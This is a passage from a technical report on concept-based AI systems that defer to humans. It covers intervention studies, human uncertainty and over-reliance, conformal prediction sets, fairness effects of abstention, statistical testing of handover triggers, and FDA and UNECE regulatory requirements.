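| CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On the skin lesions, correcting up to two of the CLIP-labelled concepts lowered accuracy to 60.0%. The bird figures come from a single training run on 25 species, but they still show why developers should not choose a model for handover by its unaided accuracy alone. The model that was far more accurate on its own became much less accurate with human help.

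A correction can also have almost no effect. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and if its detector never learned to recognise the concept, the two vectors are nearly identical. In a version of the task where 87.5% of the robots were of one type, ProbCBM predicted that type for every robot, and corrections rarely changed its answer until the person had corrected every concept.

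Developers can cause the same problem by constraining the front-end model. Forcing the weight for "has knees" to zero made the standard model more accurate before corrections, because its detector could not reliably detect knees. But the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

### An expert and a language model with the same accuracy

Whether an answer helps also depends on where the person makes mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at the robots and answered the same questions. Each was right about 80% of the time. The standard model recovered 42% of the gain that perfect answers would have brought when the expert answered, and 11% when the language model did.

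The difference came from knees, the concept that needed correction most often. The expert was right about every concept 80% of the time, including knees, while the language model was right about knees only 50% of the time. For one correction per robot on the most complete concept list, accuracy was as follows:

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 84.5% |
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
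| Language model, with the expert's answers about knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers about knees | 84.0% |
| Someone who is always right | 91.8% |

Swapping the answers on any other concept changed the result by at most 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, older model, and a newer one may well recognise knees. But whether a person or a model answers the questions, developers should measure how accurate the answers are on the concepts the system will ask about, especially in cases where the detector is wrong.

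More questions did not help the fallible expert. Accuracy was 88.6% with up to one correction, 86.6% with up to three and 86.0% with all of them. The likely reason is that the expert replaced some estimates that were more reliable than the expert's own answers. Learned deferral would avoid asking such questions. A system that has already asked can weigh the answer against the detector's estimate. Suppose a calibrated detector gives "streaks" a probability of 5%, and a person who is right 80% of the time says they are present. If their errors are independent, the new odds are

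$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 0.21,$$

a probability of about 17%. Overwriting the estimate would have set it to 100%. This calculation is only safe in familiar conditions.

### When the person is unsure

People are often unsure for good reason, for example when a bird's tail is outside the picture. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* found that models trained only on definite concept values handled uncertain answers poorly. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

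A word such as "probably" doesn't specify how likely an answer is or what the alternatives are. The original annotators of the bird photographs could mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When the researchers passed these answers to a model, the number they chose for "probably" sometimes changed its accuracy dramatically. They also had to guess which alternatives the annotator had in mind. Someone who is "probably" sure that a bill is dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the answers much less useful.

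They therefore showed 89 people two photographs each and asked them to give a percentage for every possible value of all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, though the many correct zeros for rare values, such as purple, made their calibration look better than it was. People tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely values and too high for likely ones, and they often answered 0% or 100%. The measured errors are uncertain because the researchers treated the average labels for each species as the truth.

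Some of these answers corrected a model's wrong species prediction, but others made a correct prediction wrong. The researchers still argue that forcing people to sound certain may be worse. People's errors are partly predictable, so a developer can calibrate a regular reviewer much like a detector. If a reviewer's "probably present" is right 75% of the time, the system should record it as a 75% probability.

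### Showing people a prediction set

A system can also help the person by showing a conformal prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with three tasks: naming an object seen for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. They matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so the conformal sets differed mainly in being smaller on average and growing when the model was uncertain.

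| Task | Average size of conformal set | Effect on accuracy compared with no help | Effect on accuracy compared with three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The effects are in standard deviations of individual accuracy, and all six are statistically significant. On emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets clearly saved time only on names.

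These results support showing conformal sets to people who make the final decision, with two reservations. On emotions and names, the model's single best answer was more accurate than people were, even when they had help. Where the model was weak, as with bandages and batteries, its suggestions tended to make people less accurate.

The benefit may also be smaller in a handover system, because the sets in the trial helped most when they contained a single answer, and a handover system usually decides those cases without asking a person. For a yes-or-no concept, the set that triggers a question is often "present or absent", which gives the person no information. Sets are more useful for concepts with several values, such as wing colour, where they can rule out some of the values.

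### Over-reliance and fatigue

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people correct a model's concepts when they can. In two studies with 705 people in total, participants classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or ten photographs as one of two sparrow species. The model was right about eight of the ten.

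| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts as well as the label did not significantly change their overall accuracy. It did help with emails that the model labeled wrongly, where people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

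People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones alone. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts in emails and 33% in sparrows. Excluding the roughly one third of participants who never changed anything, the rates would be about 34% and 51%, so even people who made changes missed many errors. A system that displays its estimates and waits for objections will therefore miss errors that a direct question might catch.

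Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only for sparrows, where people were right in 88% of cases when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. More motivated people may have made more changes, which would explain part of the gap. The type of concept may also matter, because anyone can check whether a sparrow's chest is striped, while "time pressure" in an email is open to interpretation.

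There is less evidence on fatigue. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that both experts and laypeople made fewer changes to concepts as the sessions went on. They may have learned how the model behaved, or the novelty may have worn off. Laypeople kept making more changes when the concepts were wrong, which suggests they were still paying attention. But the changes were voluntary, and only about half of the experts' changes corrected errors. People who answer alerts throughout a shift may tire differently, so operators should track whether reviewers' accuracy falls as the number of questions per hour rises.

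### Designing the question

The system should ask about one concept that the person can see, such as "Are there streaks at the edge of this lesion?", and show the original image. The person should answer before seeing the model's estimate. None of these studies compared answering before and after seeing the estimate, but people in Bogani and colleagues' studies left many concepts uncorrected, so asking people only to approve an estimate is risky. If the person copies the estimate, their answer adds no evidence, but the odds calculation above would count the model's evidence twice. Once the person has answered, the system can show its estimate and ask them to look again if the two disagree.

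If a person takes over the whole case, the concepts are worth showing along with the label, given the results on emails. A conformal set may also help. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the screen showed the probability that the set contained the answer, for example 92%. That figure may be too high for the difficult cases that reach a human, so developers should instead show how often the set contained the answer in those cases.

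The answer options should keep different kinds of doubt apart:

| Answer | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Present or absent | update the estimate, allowing for how often this person is right about this concept |
| Probably present or probably absent | use the share of such answers from this person that turned out to be right |
| Not visible here | keep the calibrated estimate, mark it as unconfirmed and do not ask again about this image |
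| None of the listed values | hand over the whole case |

Recording "not visible" as "absent" can change the outcome. In the earlier lesion example, streaks are present and the system asks about a bluish-white veil, which the detector rates at 30%. If the dermatologist cannot tell and the system records "absent", the predicted probability of melanoma falls to 60%. If the system keeps the detector's 30%, the prediction stays at 70.5%, and if it records 50%, the prediction rises to 77.5%. A system that requires 70% confidence for a diagnosis would abstain in the first case and diagnose melanoma in the other two.

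A "none of the listed values" option would have caught the cartoon robots with unfamiliar feet. When a person chooses it, the developer learns that the concept list is incomplete, and further questions from the same list are unlikely to help.

The system should also hand over the whole case when a concept that could change the decision is not visible and the data have shifted, because neither the person nor the detector can supply a reliable value. It should do the same when a person contradicts several confident estimates in one image, because the remaining estimates are then suspect too. Correcting the concepts may also fail to fix the decision if the model can use information from the image that bypasses them.

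## Testing the trigger before it is relied on

A hospital that buys a concept-based model, or an authority that licenses a robot, has to judge whether the trigger is good enough. It needs several measurements besides overall accuracy, because a system can be accurate on average and still fail to call a human when it is wrong. These measurements should all be taken at the threshold the system will use, because changing the threshold improves some of them and worsens others.

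### What to measure

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 concept estimates, of which 50 are wrong, and the trigger flags 120 estimates, including 35 of the wrong ones. The trigger has caught 70% of the errors, and 29% of its flags were necessary. Of the 880 estimates it let through, 15 are wrong, so their accuracy is 98.3%. Accuracy would have been 95% if the trigger had never fired, and about the same if it had flagged 120 estimates at random, since it would have caught only about six errors. Approvers should ask how the trigger compares with flagging the same number of estimates at random.

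The share of alarms that are necessary also depends on how often the detector is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 estimates were wrong and the trigger were just as good at separating right estimates from wrong ones, the share would fall from 29% to about 7%. A developer who tests on difficult cases will therefore report a smaller share of needless alarms than staff will experience.

| Measurement | How it can mislead | What else to ask for |
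|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong concepts flagged | a trigger that always fires scores 100% | number of alarms, and the share for errors that change the decision |
| Share of necessary alarms | looks better on difficult test cases | the same figure on an ordinary mix of cases |
| Accuracy among cases not deferred | may describe only a few easy cases | automation rate, and accuracy for each group |
| Set coverage per concept and condition | sets that contain every value always count as correct | error rate among single-valued sets |
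| Lead time | an average leaves out failures without an alarm | share of all failures with enough warning |
| Human work | a count of questions ignores how long each one takes | minutes per case, and the load in the busiest hour |

Lead time is especially easy to misread when it is reported as an average, because some alarms may still come too late. Suppose a robot fails 20 times and the alarm sounds in 15 of those cases, on average 8 seconds before the damage. If a person needs 6 seconds to take over and four of the alarms came less than 6 seconds ahead, the person had enough time in only 11 of the 20 failures.

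The first measurement needs the true values of concepts that the trigger did not flag, which a working system does not collect. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a decision-maker learns the true outcome only for the people it accepts. In a handover system, people have to label a random sample of the unflagged estimates. In the example, they might check 88 of the 880 and find two errors, which suggests that the trigger missed 20 errors in total and flagged 64% of all errors. Because the sample contains only two errors, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is wide, from about 33% to 94%.

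### Gaps between groups

Abstaining on doubtful cases usually raises average accuracy, but it can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest x-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

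Abstention can then make things worse. In an invented example of 100 untreated patients with fluid, the model is confident and right about 20, confident and wrong about 40, and uncertain about 40, half of whom it gets right. Its accuracy is 40%. If it hands over the uncertain cases, it is right about 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%. Fewer patients receive a wrong answer from the model (40 instead of 60), but its remaining decisions about this group are less accurate, even though average accuracy over all patients may well have risen.

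When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. On pairs of sentences, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, abstaining helped every group. This training requires developers to know the group of each training example.

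Later work supports the warning. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to be most uncertain about under-represented groups, so abstaining can widen existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that confidence thresholds harm small subgroups most, and that checks on broad groups miss this. The alternative it proposes assesses a small subgroup partly by the larger groups it belongs to, and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent prediction.

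Developers often report the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. If a model added ten points to every score in one group, that group's AUC would stay the same, but more of its members would cross the threshold for a diagnosis. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes this pattern, with over-diagnosis in some groups and under-diagnosis in others. Approvers should ask for each group's automation rate, accuracy and the share of its errors that are flagged, all measured at the threshold that will be used. They should also ask for the accuracy of the final decisions once the humans have answered.

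### The Sudoku benchmark

Skirzyński and colleagues designed their Sudoku benchmark so that human work would be easy to count. It has 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with printed starting digits, handwritten solutions and small notes in some cells. A board is valid only if all 27 row, column and block concepts hold. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided, and

$$\text{WorkSaved}=\text{automation rate}-\text{average share of concepts a person checks per board}.$$

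The table shows the results for the standard concept bottleneck model. "Blurred" boards have 10 pixels per cell instead of 50, which makes the handwriting hard to read.

| Boards | Measure | No checks | Up to three per deferred board | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | automation rate | 79.8% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| Clear | WorkSaved | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| Blurred | automation rate | 58.8% | 70.6% | 88.5% |
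| Blurred | WorkSaved | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

A black-box model without concepts automated only 2.6% of the clear boards, probably because it had to learn the whole rule for validity at once and was rarely confident enough. This is strong evidence that concepts help in this kind of task. The evidence that human checks help on clear boards is weaker, since three checks improved WorkSaved by two points and the standard error of each average was about six. The improvement on blurred boards was almost eight points.

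The drop to 74.5% when people check everything is partly due to how WorkSaved is calculated. If the model still abstains after 27 checks, WorkSaved counts the board as a full human review and also subtracts the checks. But a person who has checked all 27 rules already knows whether the board is valid. Without this double counting, checking everything would save about 86% of the work on clear boards, slightly more than stopping after three. For skin lesions the original calculation is more realistic, because someone who has confirmed every concept may still need to work out the diagnosis.

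The accuracy target has a large effect on how many boards the model can decide without any checks. With a target of 95% instead of 99%, the same model would decide 94.8% of clear boards and 77.4% of blurred ones this way. An automation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states the target. The best limit on checks also varied, from three per deferred board on clear images to eight on blurred ones. Choosing the limit on separate validation boards gave a result only about half a percentage point worse than the best choice in hindsight.

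The benchmark also shows how small errors add up. On clear boards, the detector was right about 97.5% of the concepts. If its errors were independent, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept would be

$$1-0.975^{27}\approx 50\%.$$

The actual share of boards with a wrong concept was 25%, because errors cluster. One misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. The digit error rate gives a better prediction, since a rate of 0.3% over 81 cells means about 22% of boards should contain a misread digit. On blurred boards the digit error rate was only 1.1%, but 59% of boards had a wrong concept, as the same calculation predicts. A single wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid, which happened on 10% of the clear boards and 28% of the blurred ones.

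Human errors add up in the same way. Joren and colleagues assume that people confirm every concept correctly, and the Sudoku results depend on the same assumption. If someone is right about each rule 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they would make at least one mistake on 24% of the boards they checked completely.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to tasks such as document checking, where many conditions must all be met, but warn that the savings may be smaller on real data.

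### How many trials are enough

If a trigger misses nothing in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is the value $p$ for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$. This is approximately $3/n$, so 300 trials without a miss give an upper limit of about 1%. The table gives the number of trials needed for a given limit.

| Misses found | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
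|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

Each trial in this test must be a case where the trigger should have fired. If a robot fails in 5% of its episodes, it takes about 6,000 episodes to collect 300 failures. Developers can provoke failures to save time, but provoked failures may be easier to detect than natural ones.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred images from 30 patients, ten from each, contain less information than 300 images from 300 patients. With a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, the effective number is

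$$\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\times0.5}\approx 55,$$

and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If a developer adjusts the trigger after a miss, the count starts again with new cases. A claim about a particular group needs enough trials from that group.

### A staged test

Before either sees any results, the developer should set the threshold and the approver should set the pass marks. The first stage uses held-out data, preferably from sites and patients not included in development. People label the concepts without seeing the model's estimates, and the developer reports every measurement in the first table for each important concept and group. This stage is safe and relatively cheap, but it covers only conditions that someone has already recorded.

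In the second stage, the developer changes the conditions on purpose. Image tests add noise, hidden body parts, unfamiliar backgrounds and concept values missing from the list. Robot tests also include a weaker battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor. The pass mark should be based on the errors that remain after the trigger has fired. A system may become less accurate in fog and still pass if it hands over the cases it would get wrong.

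Next, the system runs silently beside the people who do the work now. It records what it would have decided and when it would have asked a human, but nobody sees this. Because people decide every case, the approver also learns the truth about cases the system would have handled alone. Silent running cannot show how people react to alarms, or whether they begin to trust the system too much. If the system is an agent such as a robot, silent running also misses the situations that its own mistakes would lead to, because a human is steering. The robot must therefore also drive itself in an enclosed area with someone at the emergency stop.

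The last stage is limited use on low-risk cases, with enough staff to take over everything at short notice. People keep checking a random sample of the decisions the system makes alone, and written rules define when it must stop.

Such rules need to account for repeated checks. The earlier limit, which stops the system at four errors in a sample of 20, works well for a single check. But if the operator repeats the check every week for a year, a system whose error rate stays at 5% has a 56% chance of being stopped unnecessarily. Raising the limit to five errors lowers that chance to about 13%. If the error rate rose to 30%, the five-error limit would still stop the system within two weeks 94% of the time. Some events, such as a failure that raised no alarm and could have injured someone, should stop the system at once.

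### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what manufacturers should submit. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency plans to finalise the guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

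Several of its recommendations bear directly on a handover trigger. Manufacturers should:

- explain how they chose any thresholds and calibrated the output;
- describe the statistical confidence of the predictions in the public summary;
- report performance for important subgroups at each threshold, with confidence intervals;
- test foreseeable changes in the input data where the risk calls for it;
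- compare users with and without the device when a human makes the final decision.

The draft also suggests that clinical validation at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. These recommendations cover the device's outputs in general, so a hospital that wants figures for each concept should ask for them.

The binding duties are narrower. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring the performance of devices that reach the market because they are equivalent to an existing one. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The proposed framework would consider how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device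 Framework* (2026). A trigger affects how independently a device acts because it determines which decisions the device makes alone.

A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the global technical regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must have a safety management system, test the vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor them once they are in use. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

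*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance figure. A manufacturer whose safety argument depends on a handover trigger would therefore have to justify its own measures and limits. The adopted rules also touch on human attention. One provision in the accompanying UN Regulation refers to a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, a person can look at the road without knowing that the car has misjudged an obstacle.

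### The experiment that would test the whole idea

The staged test shows whether one product is acceptable. None of the robot studies described so far settles the broader question of whether concept uncertainty can rescue a robot after it leaves simulation. The robot tag experiment came closest, but its oracle corrected concepts at every step instead of waiting for a trigger.

A decisive version would run the same transferred robot, from the same starting positions, under five conditions:

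1. Nobody corrects anything.
2. An oracle corrects a concept only when the trigger fires for it.
3. The oracle makes the same number of corrections at random times and on random concepts.
4. The oracle corrects every concept from the start of the game until it has used up that number.
5. The oracle corrects every concept at every step.

The second, third and fourth conditions take equal human effort. To keep it equal in every game, the researchers would first play a game with the trigger, count the corrections, and allow the same number in the matching games. If $W_i$ is the win rate in condition $i$, the trigger recovers the share

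$$\frac{W_2-W_1}{W_5-W_1}$$

of what complete correction could achieve. With the tag robots' win rates of 25% and 95%, a trigger that raised wins to 74% would recover 70% of the possible gain.

If the trigger did no better than random corrections, the detector's uncertainty would be a poor guide to when the robot needs help or to which concept needs correcting. A sixth condition could separate these explanations by keeping the trigger's timing but correcting a random concept. If early, constant correction did best, the robot would probably need good estimates at the start more than it needs a trigger. The researchers should also record the detector's confidence in the uncorrected games to see whether its uncertainty rises on the concepts it gets wrong.

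The experiment would need almost 90 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 75% and 55%. With 20 games per condition, as in the tag study, the chance is only about one in four.

If the trigger works with an oracle, the researchers should repeat the games with people, who may not be able to supply angles and distances in time.
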